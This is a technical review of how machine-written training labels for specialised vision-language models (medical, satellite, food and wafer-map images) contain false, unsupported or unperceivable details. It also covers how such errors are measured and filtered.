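# Machine-made instruction data for specialised vision-language models: wrong labels, invented visual detail and what survives of domain adaptation

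## Vision-language models, specialised domains and the shortage of labels

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that takes an image and text as input and writes text as output. It can, for example, answer the question "How many buses are there?" about a street photograph, or write a report on a chest X-ray. Developers usually train a VLM on everyday pictures first. To use it in radiology, pathology, remote sensing (the study of satellite and aerial images) or food analysis, they train it further on material from that field. This further training is called domain adaptation, and the general model it starts from is called the base model.

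Domain adaptation needs many images paired with questions and correct answers, but the people qualified to write those answers are few and expensive. Developers therefore often use a model to write them. Some of the model's answers are false, others go beyond what the image shows, and the adapted model learns from all of them. Researchers have not yet established how much skill in the field the adapted model gains this way, or how often its answers then include things that are not in the image, and the quality of the evidence is very uneven.

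### The parts of a model

Most VLMs that answer questions have the same three parts. *Vision-Language Modeling Meets Remote Sensing* (Weng, Pang and Xia, 2025) lists them as a vision encoder, a connector and a large language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. The connector converts these vectors into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the converted vectors together with the question and writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

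The connector can be as simple as a single matrix. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, which set the pattern for many later models. LLaVA uses a matrix to join the encoder from CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, to the language model Vicuna. If Z is the encoder's output and W the matrix, the language model receives H = W·Z. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, describes a version with a small neural network in place of the matrix.

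Developers rarely train all three parts. Liu and colleagues trained the connector and the language model but kept the encoder frozen, leaving its parameters unchanged. This saves computing time, but the language model can only use the information the encoder provides. The developers of *LLaVAR* (2023), a variant of LLaVA for images that contain writing, also froze the encoder. They warned that this might limit how well the model reads text, since CLIP had been trained only to match images and captions in general. Ye and Tang's survey of medical models, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Medicine* (2025), includes some built differently, such as MAIRA-1, which has an encoder made for chest X-rays, and R2GenGPT, whose developers trained only the connector.

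### Instruction tuning and its loss

Instruction data consist of examples with an image, a question or request, and the answer that the model should learn to give. That answer is the label. Instruction tuning is training on such examples, and its goal is to make the label more probable. For one example the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L}\log P(w_j \mid x, q, w_1,\ldots,w_{j-1})$$

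where x is the image, q the question, and w₁ to w_L are the tokens of the label. Weng and colleagues give the same expression averaged over a batch of examples. At each position the model assigns a probability to the correct next token, given the image, the question and the label up to that point. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss.

Suppose the label for a chest X-ray reads "small left pleural effusion" (fluid around the left lung). If the model gives "left" a probability of 0.1, that token adds 2.3 to the sum; at 0.9 it adds about 0.1. Training therefore raises the probability of "left". This happens even if the fluid is on the right, because the formula doesn't compare the label with the image.

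Training usually has two stages. In the first, Liu and colleagues trained only the connector, using about 595,000 captioned web images, to align image vectors with the language model's word vectors. Each example paired a request for a brief description of the image with its caption as the answer. In the second stage, they trained the connector and the language model together on 158,000 instruction examples: 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions. GPT-4 wrote these from captions and lists of object positions, without seeing the images. Medical models such as LLaVA-Med and XrayGPT follow the same two stages with medical material.

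Errors in the data probably matter more in the second stage. *LLaVAR* argued that caption training tolerates noisy data because the language model is frozen at that point. Once its parameters can change, a faulty label can alter how the model writes answers.

### General models on specialised images

In 2023 it was easy to argue for adaptation, because general assistants had learned from web pictures, which look very different from biomedical images. Li, Wong and colleagues wrote in *LLaVA-Med* that such an assistant may behave "like a layperson", either declining to answer a biomedical question or giving a wrong or invented answer. Weng and colleagues see a similarly large gap between ordinary photographs and satellite images.

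That description no longer fits the best general models. Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University. On its first version, in September 2025, radiologists scored 83% and the best model about 30%. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that within three months a general model from Google had overtaken radiology trainees on the same 50 cases. The second version, in 2026, has 200 cases and also scores confidence. A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong one loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 of 2,000 points and the best of 16 models 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. On plain accuracy, the strongest model came close to the radiologists.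 Models with openly available parameters and models made for medicine did worse. They tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium to high confidence.

Results in pathology are similar and give more detail on what the models can see. *CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 open and four proprietary models on microscope images of tissue. In one task, the models judged whether statements about the visible tissue were true, so guessing would score 50%. The proprietary models were right on 83.2–93.2% of the statements. The median open model was right on 62.0%, and only 3.4 points of its score came from having the images. Diagnoses were unreliable even for the best models. When the researchers asked each ten-option question ten times with the options rotated, the best proprietary model was right every time on 61.7% of the teaching cases, and the best open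 model on 17.9%.

The best open model was Qwen3.5-9B, a general-purpose model. On a single pass through the ten options, it scored 50.6%, against 41.8% for ScaleReasoner-R1, the strongest pathology model listed. But when the models had to name the diagnosis without options, the specialised Patho-R1-7B scored highest among the open models, with 34.7 against Qwen's 29.7. The models differ in age and in base model, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of adaptation. They do mean that a developer in 2026 starts from a much higher baseline than one in 2023.

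In *ClinEdge*, Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026) tested seven leading models on 32 real patient cases and concluded that the models "stop reading an image at the first finding". The sample is small, and the researchers chose cases with features known to cause errors in such systems, so the result shows a type of error but not how common it is.

### Why expert labels are scarce

Radiology reports take experienced specialists time to write, and Ye and Tang point out that they may still contain mistakes. Instruction data must go beyond a report and include varied questions, each with a full answer. Liu and colleagues found that people produce such data slowly and that the task is hard to define for crowd workers. Privacy is another obstacle, because patient images and records cannot be shared freely. In *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data*, Zhang, Hu and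 colleagues (2026) list privacy and the cost of real data among the reasons developers turn to generated data, but warn that generated data can also leak personal information.

Privacy matters less in remote sensing, but image descriptions are lacking. In their survey, Weng and colleagues judge the older caption collections too small and too uniform to teach a model general knowledge of the field. RS5M therefore offers more than five million image–text pairs, some taken from existing datasets and the rest made by running a captioning model over three large sets of satellite images. Weng and colleagues add that the accuracy of machine-generated captions is still hard to guarantee.

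Expert time is short even for test sets, which are far smaller than training sets. CaseScope includes 436 cases from a teaching library. A language-model agent checked all of them and flagged 64, and a pathologist then re-examined only those 64 diagnoses. Even this level of checking would be a large project for a training set of several hundred thousand answers.

Expert labels also contain errors, so a comparison between machine-made and human labels compares two imperfect sources. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), three board-certified radiologists read 80 chest X-rays that each contained the finding in question, and recognised it in 81.3%, 73.8% and 58.8% of cases. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.268, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement. The researchers had selected the cases based on the answers of four VLMs, so agreement may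 well be higher on routine films.

A machine-made label is a training answer written by a model. The model that writes it is the generator, and the model that learns from it is the student. The literature uses the term "self-generated" loosely. Li and colleagues apply it to the LLaVA-Med data, although GPT-4 wrote those data and a different model learned from them. Here, a label is self-generated only if the student or a model derived from the same base model wrote it. This narrower definition is useful because an outside generator may have knowledge that the student lacks or detect things that the student cannot.

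### Three faults of a label

A visual hallucination is a statement about an image that the image does not support. The term usually refers to the output of a finished model, but a model that generates training data can also hallucinate, and its hallucination then becomes a label. Labels can be wrong in three ways. The differences are easiest to see on a single chest X-ray, the type of image that most radiology models handle, according to *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026).

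A chest X-ray might show fluid around the right lung and, at the top of the same lung, the very fine line of a small pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The generator writes an answer with three statements.

| Statement in the label | Fault | Why it is a fault |
|---|---|---|
| "There is fluid around the left lung." | False label | The image contradicts it. |
| "The fluid has increased since last week." | Unsupported detail | It may be true, but a single film cannot show it. |
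| "A fine line at the top of the right lung indicates a small pneumothorax." | Unperceived detail | It is true and a radiologist can see it, but the student cannot make it out. |

A radiologist looking at the film would catch the false label. To catch the unsupported detail, a reviewer has to ask whether anyone could know it from the image alone. This detail is easy to miss because the patient's record may confirm it.

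The unperceived detail passes both checks because the statement is correct, but a particular student may be unable to detect what it describes. The encoders in LLaVAR took images of 224 or 336 pixels on each side. A chest X-ray covers roughly 40 centimetres, so at 224 pixels each pixel spans almost 2 millimetres, and a thinner line can disappear before the language model receives any input. A student with a finer encoder might detect the line, and the same label would then be sound. Finding unperceived details therefore requires testing the student as well as reviewing the data.

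### Two measures: CHAIR and POPE

Much of the research on visual hallucination relies on two measures made for everyday photographs. CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) comes from Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*. A program extracts the objects that a caption mentions and compares them with the objects known to be in the picture. There are two versions:

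$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are absent}}{\text{all mentioned objects}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences with an absent object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

CHAIR_i is the share of objects named in a caption that are not in the image, so lower is better. If a caption names a dog, a ball and a bench but the image has no bench, its CHAIR_i is one third. The measure covers 80 object types from the MSCOCO photo collection and ignores wrong colours, numbers or positions. In the 2018 tests, between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions on the standard test set named at least one object that was not in the image.

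CHAIR scores depend heavily on how much a model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked the original LLaVA for "a short caption" and for "a brief description". With the second prompt, the average answer length rose from 64 to 91 words, and CHAIR_i rose from 10.5% to 18.8%. A training method that only shortens answers can therefore appear to reduce hallucination.

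The same researchers proposed POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which replaces captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?". They used 500 images with six questions each, half about objects that are present and half about absent ones. They chose the absent objects at random, from the most frequent objects in the collection ("popular"), or from those that most often appear alongside the objects in the image ("adversarial"). Across the three selections, LLaVA answered "yes" to 95–99% of the questions, and its accuracy was 51–54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 67–69, but a model that always answers "yes" would get 66.7, so F1 has to be read alongside the share of "yes" answers.

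These figures describe models from 2023, but researchers still use the test. For example, in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning on a different image task lowered POPE accuracy below the base model's. Both measures have a gap in specialised fields, since the 80 object types include neither a pneumothorax nor a tumour.

The even split between "yes" and "no" is worth keeping in medical versions. All 80 chest X-rays that the three radiologists read contained the finding, so "yes" was always correct. LLaVA-Med scored 100%, a control system that received only the text scored 83.8%, and the radiologists' majority answer scored 76.3%.

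## How models write instruction data for specialised images

When a model writes about an image, its statements can come from the image, from text supplied with the image, or from general knowledge acquired in training. The inputs developers give the generator affect which faults the labels are likely to have. A generator that works only from text can easily describe things the image does not show, while one that works only from the image has no text to copy but may misread the image.

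In medicine, the text is usually a figure caption from a research article. Authors write captions for people reading the whole article, so a caption often mentions the patient's history, an earlier scan or the final diagnosis. If the generator includes these facts, the student learns them as if they were visible in the image.

### Writing from text alone

Li and colleagues generated the LLaVA-Med data from text because the version of GPT-4 that accepts images was not yet public. They started with PMC-15M, a collection of 15 million figures and captions from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. They sampled 60,000 figures that each contained a single chest X-ray, CT scan, MRI scan, microscope image of tissue or photograph of organs. Some captions were too short to support a conversation, so the researchers added the sentences from the article that mention the figure. GPT-4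 received this text and a few sample conversations, then wrote several rounds of questions and answers about each image.

Li and colleagues told GPT-4 that it could not see the image but asked it to write as if it could. GPT-4 had to avoid words such as "caption" and "mentioned" and present its information as being "in the image". It also had to leave out specific dates, numbers and names, because these might reveal that the conversation came from text. Leaving them out removes some unsupported details, but the other rules make the rest harder to find, because the wording of a label no longer shows whether a statement describes the scan or repeats the article.

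One of the published examples uses a chest CT scan from a case report in *The appropriate use of radiography in clinical practice* (Pringle and Wyatt, 2006). The patient was a 54-year-old woman with back pain who had lost 23 pounds within a month. She had the chest CT after an MRI scan of her spine raised the suspicion of cancer. The caption describes the primary malignant lesion as a large cavitating lesion (a mass with a hollow centre) in the upper lobe of the right lung, probably extending into the chest wall. The article's text places it towards the back of the lobe.

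GPT-4 turned this text into three question-and-answer pairs. It never received the scan, so everything it wrote came from the text or from general knowledge. The table sorts GPT-4's statements by whether a radiologist could confirm them from the image.

| Statement in GPT-4's answers | Basis | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| The lesion is at the back of the right upper lobe. | Readable from the image | The article supplied the position, and a reader can check it on the scan. |
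| It probably extends into the chest wall. | Readable from the image, with some doubt | The caption is equally cautious. One picture from a CT scan may not settle the matter. |
| A cavitating lesion has a hollow space, which can form when the tissue inside dies. | General knowledge | This holds for such lesions in any patient. |
| Infections, autoimmune diseases and cancer can cause such lesions. | General knowledge | This also holds for any patient. |
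| The lesion in this scan suggests cancer. | Taken from the text | The caption calls the lesion malignant. |
| The cavity may result from the rapid growth of cancer cells. | General knowledge, applied to a diagnosis from the text | It is relevant only if the lesion is cancer. |
| Confirming the diagnosis would take further tests, such as a biopsy. | General knowledge | The article already gives the diagnosis: small-cell lung cancer that had spread to the skeleton. |

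The problem is the statement that the lesion suggests cancer. A radiologist might well suspect cancer from the scan, but the same answer lists infection and autoimmune disease as possible causes. GPT-4 most likely favoured cancer because of the caption, which was written by people who knew about the weight loss, the spinal scan and the final diagnosis. The student model is not given any of this information and learns to associate a hollow mass with malignancy, although the answer at least recommends further tests.

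A clearer case appears in the reference answers that Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write for grading LLaVA-Med. Working again from text, this time about a chest X-ray, GPT-4 answered that the X-ray was from day 2 of the patient's admission and showed "rapidly worsening" cloudy areas in the lungs. A single X-ray shows neither the day of admission nor a change over time. The researchers used these answers for evaluation, not training, but GPT-4 wrote them from the same kind of input as the training data.

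One of the sample conversations in the prompt handles such facts better. The user tells the assistant that the patient needed a ventilator on day 14 in hospital, and the assistant bases its reply on "the information you provided". A student can learn from an example like this to use a fact from the question without presenting it as visible in the image.

Text-only generation can also produce false labels, because GPT-4 has to guess what the picture looks like. Li and colleagues found many hallucinated examples in the first version of their data. They collected keywords typical of these examples, deleted every conversation that contained one, and kept extending the list. This filter cannot check a finding against the scan, and the researchers expected that some poor examples had survived.

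Labels may also describe details that the student model cannot see. People who write medical articles examine the original scans, while LLaVA-Med receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, a resolution that Li and colleagues acknowledge may be too low to show important details. GPT-4 had no information about this limit. The caption of the chest CT also mentions suspected enlarged lymph nodes near the root of the right lung. GPT-4 happened to leave them out, but a label that mentioned them could have been correct and still described something the student could not make out.

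### Giving the generator both image and text

Once models could accept images, developers could have the generator check the caption against the picture. In *HuatuoGPT-Vision, Towards Injecting Medical Visual Knowledge into Multimodal LLMs at Scale*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, to build a dataset called PubMedVision.

They first merged three public collections of figures from biomedical articles. Most were charts and graphs, so they filtered heavily, removing figures whose captions contained fewer than five medical terms, images smaller than 336 by 336 pixels, and figures with nearly identical captions. They also trained a classifier to separate medical images from charts, using 1,000 images they had labelled by hand and 10,000 labelled by GPT-4V. The classifier was 91% accurate on validation images. After filtering, 914,960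 images remained.

Some items consist of several related images. For each item, GPT-4V received the images, the caption and the sentences that refer to the figure. It wrote a general description, a question and an answer. The researchers paired the description with a standard request such as "Please describe this picture", so each item produced two training examples, for a total of about 1.3 million.

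Chen and colleagues compared four descriptions of the same figure to show what the image adds. The figure shows three slices of a CT scan taken after a patient's operation for a haemorrhage in the cerebellum, at the back of the brain. The blood had disappeared, and there was less swelling and less hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain's cavities.

| How the description came about | What it states about the haemorrhage | Main faults |
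|---|---|---|
| Original caption and article text, unchanged | The haemorrhage has completely resorbed. | Unsupported detail: this requires an earlier scan. |
| GPT-4 rewrites the text without the image | The haemorrhage has fully resorbed, and the treatment was a success. | Unsupported detail, and a false label: the three slices become one. |
| GPT-4V describes the image without the text | Nothing about this patient's haemorrhage. | False label: two of the slices supposedly show a contrast agent. |
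| GPT-4V receives the image and the text | There is no sign of haemorrhage, "suggesting complete resorption". | Unsupported detail, in weaker form. |

The slices can show that there is no blood in the cerebellum, but a healthy cerebellum has none either, so they cannot show that there was blood before. The original caption is correct in the article, where readers know about the earlier scan. It becomes a faulty label when a developer pairs it with this figure alone and asks a student model to describe the image. GPT-4 made the label worse when it rewrote the caption, adding that the image illustrates a successful treatment.

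Chen and colleagues consider the description based on both the image and the caption the best of the four, and the comparison supports this. GPT-4V counted the slices correctly, recognised that the scan was made without contrast agent and stated directly that there was no blood. But it also took the resorption from the caption and referred to "previously noted hydrocephalus". A description limited to the image would have stopped after saying that there was no bleeding and that the brain's cavities looked normal. The image therefore helped GPT-4V avoid false statements but did not stop it from repeating the patient's history.

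The way Chen and colleagues varied the question-and-answer examples creates further risks. They wrote ten scenarios, such as a specialist teaching an intern or a doctor talking to a patient's family, and sampled from these for each prompt. In the family scenario, relatives may ask about the cause of a disease, its severity and its treatment. One published answer first mentions nodules in the lungs and masses in the liver, then discusses antibiotics, chemotherapy and surgery. The advice is cautious, but it is mostly general and little of it describes the scan.

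In another scenario, a quality-control team asks an AI model about "subtle details in the image". In the published example, GPT-4V describes a microscope image of liver tissue in which some cells show slight ballooning, a form of swelling, that is "not overtly prominent". The question that follows is about signs of early ballooning, and the answer confirms them. The label is correct if the cells do look like this, but the student model in the main experiments took images of 336 by 336 pixels and may not have been able to detect the swelling. A prompt for subtle details is likely to produce many labels that depend on features the student may be unable to detect.

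Facts from the article also appear in other samples. One description of eye ultrasound images dates one of them to a month after treatment. Another gives the diameter of a lung mass as about 30 millimetres, which nobody can measure on a picture without a scale. GPT-4V probably took that figure from the text.

### Writing from the image alone

If the generator receives no text, it has no medical history to copy, but it depends entirely on its own reading of the image, and its mistakes become false labels. In the haemorrhage case, GPT-4V reported a contrast agent in the blood vessels of two slices, although the caption describes a scan without contrast. It then named infarctions, haemorrhages and tumours as conditions that such images help to evaluate, which would be true of almost any CT scan of the head.

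If the generator processes images at a higher resolution than the student, its labels can still describe details the student cannot see. Having the student write its own labels from the image removes this mismatch, but the student then trains on its own misreadings.

An image-only generator also reproduces the patterns in its training data. For part of RS5M, the large satellite dataset, the developers generated captions with BLIP-2, which they had first fine-tuned on RSITMD, a collection of 4,743 satellite images with captions written by people. He, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Remote Sensing Vision-Language Models...* that those captions are short and not very varied, and BLIP-2 then wrote millions in the same style. Short captions leave less room for error but give the student model little to learn.

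More recent pipelines split the work between several models. In *WaferSAGE*, Xu and Lian (2026) generated about 29,000 examples for the semiconductor industry, where factories do not let images of their products leave the site. The images are wafer maps, diagrams that mark the defects on the silicon disc on which manufacturers make chips. The position and shape of a defect pattern can help engineers find out what went wrong in production.

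Xu and Lian took the maps from two public collections that already had category labels, such as "Scratch" or "Edge-Ring". Some of these labels were wrong. The researchers converted each map into a vector and grouped similar maps within every category, which exposed groups that did not seem to belong. They then sampled typical and unusual maps from the groups.

Gemini 3 Flash, a model from Google, described the type, position, shape and likely cause of the defects in each selected map. DeepSeek-V3.2, a language model, converted this description into a rubric listing the terms that a correct answer must contain and the terms that would indicate a hallucination. Finally, a model used the rubric and the full description to write eight to ten questions and answers per map. The questions never name the defect type, so the student cannot get the answer from the wording.

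Only Gemini worked from the image. If it placed a scratch on the wrong side of the wafer, the rubric would list that side as correct and might treat the true side as a hallucination. The rubrics can also contain contradictions. In a published example where the defects include a ring at the edge of the wafer, the rubric lists "Ring" among the expected shapes and "Circular" among the forbidden terms.

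Causes are the main source of unsupported detail in descriptions of wafer maps, because a map shows where the defects are but not which machine produced them. Xu and Lian had Gemini describe the visible pattern and the possible causes separately, to keep observation apart from speculation. Their prompt for the full description also asks for a cause only "if pattern suggests clear cause", but the question-writing prompt asks for one or two questions about the cause of the defects in every map. The student therefore learns to give a cause even when the pattern is ambiguous.

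The rubrics are also used in reinforcement learning, which follows ordinary training on the questions and answers. The student writes its own answers, and a program scores them. The program rewards required terms and deducts 0.25 from a separate score for each forbidden one. Xu and Lian adjusted the weights of the two scores to match the judgements of another language model, settling on 0.9 for required terms and 0.1 for forbidden ones. Each forbidden term therefore lowers the combined score by only 0.025 points out of 1, which is a small penalty for mentioning a feature that is not there.

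### Training an open model as the generator

Hospitals and companies may be unable to send their images to a commercial model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (*On Domain-Adaptive Post-Training for Multimodal Large Language Models*, 2024) therefore trained an open model, LLaVA-v1.6 with eight billion parameters, to write the instruction data. They call this model a synthesiser and the models trained on its data AdaMLLM. They applied the method to biomedicine, food and remote sensing.

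The synthesiser receives an image and its caption and writes a task triplet: an instruction, a precise response that is often a single phrase, and an informative response that includes the reasoning. To teach it this format, Cheng and colleagues combined two existing datasets of general images. VisionFLAN supplied the images, instructions and short answers for 191 kinds of task, and ALLaVA supplied captions and longer answers for the same images. GPT-4V wrote ALLaVA's captions and answers, so a commercial model still influenced the data, although it never received the specialised images.

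At first, the synthesiser wrote simple questions and largely ignored the captions. Cheng and colleagues attributed this to VisionFLAN, whose annotators wrote the instructions from the images alone. The researchers then replaced 10% of the training images with blank ones. In those examples, the caption is the only useful input, so the synthesiser has to learn to use it.

This step could also teach the synthesiser to invent details. The answers in the training data describe the original pictures, so if an answer mentions a detail missing from the caption, a synthesiser given a blank image can only guess it. The benefit seems to have outweighed the harm, because human raters found the answers somewhat more accurate when the training had included blank images.

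The synthesiser has no special knowledge of medicine or satellite images, so Cheng and colleagues expected errors and added a consistency filter. It uses Llama-3-8B, a language model that does not receive the image. The model reads the instruction and both responses and chooses one of three verdicts:

- "Yes" if the precise response follows from the informative one. In one of the examples in the prompt, the long answer describes a golden retriever and the short answer is "dog".
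- "No" if it does not. In another example, the long answer counts four chairs and the short answer is "two".
- "Open" if the question allows many answers, such as a request for a caption and some background knowledge.

Only the triplets with a "Yes" remain, about 30% of the total. The researchers then join the two responses for the student, placing the reasoning before the conclusion. The method produced 150,000 examples from 470,000 biomedical images with their original captions, and 15,000 from 40,000 satellite images.

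The filter removes answers that contradict each other, which makes the remaining data more accurate. But it compares text with text, so it cannot detect a mistake that both responses share. The responses are also not independent, because in the training format the informative response follows the precise one in the same conversation. The synthesiser can therefore build its explanation around an earlier mistake. Other methods sample several separate answers or use several models, while Cheng and colleagues relied on a single output from a single synthesiser.

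A published example from a CT scan of the eye sockets shows how an invented detail can pass the filter. The caption describes a defect in the thin bone on the inner side of the right socket, a lack of fat and some scar tissue. The synthesiser generated a question about where the lesion was and the answer "right orbit" (eye socket), which agrees with the caption. However, the explanation also describes the lesion as denser than "the surrounding brain tissue". The caption doesn't mention density, and the tissue around the eye in its socket is mainly fat and muscle. The filter checks only whether the short answer follows from the explanation, so an invented detail in the explanation does not affect the result.

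In another example, three X-ray panels show a surgeon's device slowly pulling two ends of a bone apart. The synthesiser generated a question about what the gap between the ends is called, with the answer "Distraction". This is wrong because the word, which is printed on the panel, names the treatment phase. The explanation repeats the mistake, so the two responses agree.

A model wrote the caption for these panels. Cheng and colleagues used two sets of biomedical captions, the originals from the articles and a set that a model had rewritten for PubMedVision. When the synthesiser works from the rewritten captions, it can repeat the first model's errors and unsupported details and add its own.

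The researchers trained three student models on the same data. One was LLaVA-v1.6, the synthesiser's own base model, so its labels were self-generated. The other two, Qwen2-VL-2B and Llama-3.2-11B, had different base models from the synthesiser. Because the students' encoders differ, some students may be unable to detect details that others can.

### Templates, metadata and maps

Some developers write the labels from existing records using fixed rules. Cheng and colleagues compared their method with LLaVA-Chef, whose developers converted recipes into questions and answers this way. One example pairs a photograph of chicken nuggets with a question about the dish's name, ingredients and cooking method. The answer repeats the recipe, including the sour cream in the coating and the 30 minutes in the oven. The answer is accurate for the dish, but nobody could get those details from the photograph.

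For the same nuggets, the synthesiser instead generated a question about texture and an answer describing a crisp, golden-brown surface. This answer is much more closely connected to the image. But the recipe stayed in the training data, because Cheng and colleagues also trained their student models to describe each image with its original caption as the label, and for food that caption is the recipe.

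In remote sensing, developers have generated captions from map entries, image metadata and the positions of labelled objects. For example, a program can turn the record of an airport with four planes into a sentence, which will be correct if the record is. However, He et al. note that such captions are repetitive and often cover only part of the scene. They also found that captions made from metadata contain information unrelated to anything visible in the image.

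*Measuring and Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Dataset Generation for Remote Sensing* (Anderson, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes fMoW-mm, a dataset of 83,412 satellite images with captions. The researchers used each image's coordinates to retrieve a matching tile from OpenStreetMap, a public map of the world. They gave theoriginal image, the map tile and the metadata to GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model that also accepts images. The metadata include the location, the category of the main object and the size of a pixel on the ground. They asked GPT-4o to describe landmarks, positions, sizes, colours and quantities. They used the captions to train a version of CLIP, but developers could produce labels for a question-answering model in the same way.

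GPT-4o sometimes invented landmarks. To measure this, Anderson and colleagues compared the proper names in a caption with the names on the map and calculated a false discovery rate:

$$\text{FDR} = 1 - \frac{\text{names in the caption that are also on the map}}{\text{all names in the caption}}$$

If a caption contains four names and the map shows three of them, the rate of invented names is 25%. The researchers used this measure to decide which kind of map to provide. Higher-resolution maps led to fewer invented names, probably because GPT-4o could read them better. Maps with street names led to more, and the researchers suspect that GPT-4o misread names printed at an angle. The rate was lowest for maps without labels, but the captions became vague. The final version uses maps of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels that name landmarks but not streets.

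Anderson and colleagues also prompted GPT-4o with several different wordings and combined the answers, but this made no noticeable difference. They think the same invented name may appear in several answers and then look more credible, which is a problem for any method that treats agreement as a sign of truth.

The measure counts a name as correct if it is on the map, but a satellite image does not show the name of a hospital or a park. A student that receives only the image could produce the name only by recognising the exact place, so even a caption with a false discovery rate of zero can train it on unsupported details. The measure also does not cover errors in colour and quantity, although GPT-4o was supposed to describe both.

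He and colleagues used another combination of methods to caption about 210,000 satellite and drone images. A program wrote a simple caption from existing annotations, and a VLM expanded it using the image. VLMs also wrote other descriptions from the image. A language model then merged all of these into several short captions. The annotations give the VLM a reliable starting point, and several descriptions are likely to cover more of the scene than one. But the language model doesn't receive the image, so when two descriptions disagree, it may keep the wrong one or include both. He and colleagues filtered the results by keywords and length, but concede that some hallucinations remain.

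## Checks of the data: how many machine-made labels are wrong or unsupported

Researchers who have checked machine-made labels report error rates from below 1% to about a third. The datasets differ in quality, and the checks differ in method. A reviewer may compare a label with the image or only with the text the generator used, and may count faulty sentences or faulty answers. Some reviewers were specialist physicians and others were models.

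### Automatic checks of the LLaVA data

The highest estimate is for everyday photographs. In *HalluciDoctor*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2023) put the share of hallucinations in LLaVA's instruction data at 32.6%. GPT-4 wrote these 158,000 examples without seeing the images. One description mentions traffic lights that are not in the photograph and says people are gathering to fly kites, although they are sitting and watching.

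Yu and colleagues started from CHAIR, which counts only absent objects, and added relations between objects and attributes such as size and colour. They split each description into sentences and calculated a separate rate for each type of error:

$$\text{CHAIR}_{\text{type}} = \frac{\text{sentences with an element of that type that is not in the image}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

The headline figure of 32.6% matches the average of the error rates for objects (28.1%), relations (36.0%) and attributes (33.7%), so it is not the share of sentences or answers that contain an error. A sentence can contain several types of error, but at least 36.0% of sentences must contain one, since that many have a relation error. The share of answers with an error would be higher still. If 36% of sentences were faulty and the errors fell at random, 89% of five-sentence answers would contain at least one.

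All of these rates depend on the models used to check the data. GroundingDINO, which locates named objects in an image, was used to check objects, and BLIP, which scores how well a text matches an image, was used to check relations and attributes. If GroundingDINO misses a small bicycle, a correct mention of it counts as a hallucination. Yu and colleagues concede that the method relies on accurate annotations.

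They then applied a consistency filter to the same data. ChatGPT wrote a question about each object, relation and attribute in a description, and three VLMs answered it from the image. Another model scored how well each answer matched the description. If the three scores averaged less than 0.5, ChatGPT removed the corresponding statement.

After this cleaning, the rates fell to 8.3% for objects, 20.7% for relations and 17.1% for attributes. The two methods agree fairly well on absent objects but less well on relations. The sentences still flagged may contain errors that the filter missed, or correct statements that BLIP misclassified.

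*Instruction-Following Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models* (Shiono, Miyawaki and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower error rate for a different set of everyday photographs. People inspected 100 machine-written question-and-answer pairs and found 95 consistent with the image (95% confidence interval about 89% to 98%). GPT-4V had described the photographs, and GPT-4 had written the pairs from those descriptions, so the process began with the image. The two checks also counted different units, and a single question and answer probably makes fewer claims than one of LLaVA's long descriptions.

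### Human ratings of specialised data

Cheng and colleagues had annotators rate 200 examples from each of their datasets and from the comparison datasets. For accuracy, an answer received 5 points if both its reasoning and its conclusion were correct, 4 if only the conclusion was, 3 if only the reasoning was, 2 if neither was, and 1 if the answer was irrelevant. The researchers rescaled the ratings to 0 to 100 and averaged them.

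The result is a mean rating, not a percentage of correct answers. If a rating of 1 became 0 and a rating of 5 became 100, a score of 75 could mean that every conclusion was right but all the reasoning was wrong, or that two thirds of the answers were entirely correct and the rest were wrong in both conclusion and reasoning.

The annotators also rated how much each task drew on the image. The table gives both ratings for the synthesiser's data and the comparison data.

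| Source material | How the labels came about | Accuracy | Use of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical figures, original captions | Synthesiser, before filtering | 64.3 (short answers), 61.0 (long answers) | – |
| Biomedical figures, original captions | Synthesiser, after filtering | 75.1 | 58.9 |
| Biomedical figures, original captions | GPT-4, from text only | 84.4 | 44.9 |
| Biomedical figures, rewritten captions | Synthesiser, after filtering | 79.6 | 63.2 |
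| Biomedical figures, rewritten captions | GPT-4V, from image and text | 87.5 | 67.7 |
| Food photographs with recipes | Synthesiser, before filtering | 77.2 (short answers), 75.5 (long answers) | – |
| Food photographs with recipes | Synthesiser, after filtering | 84.3 | 21.9 |
| Food photographs with recipes | Fixed rules | 98.7 | 20.9 |

The consistency filter discarded about 70% of the examples and raised accuracy by 11 to 14 points in biomedicine and by 7 to 9 points for food. The filtered data still scored 8 to 9 points below the data from GPT-4 and GPT-4V. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this is because their tasks were harder. The synthesiser's biomedical tasks scored 83.2 for complexity, compared with 41.7 for GPT-4's.

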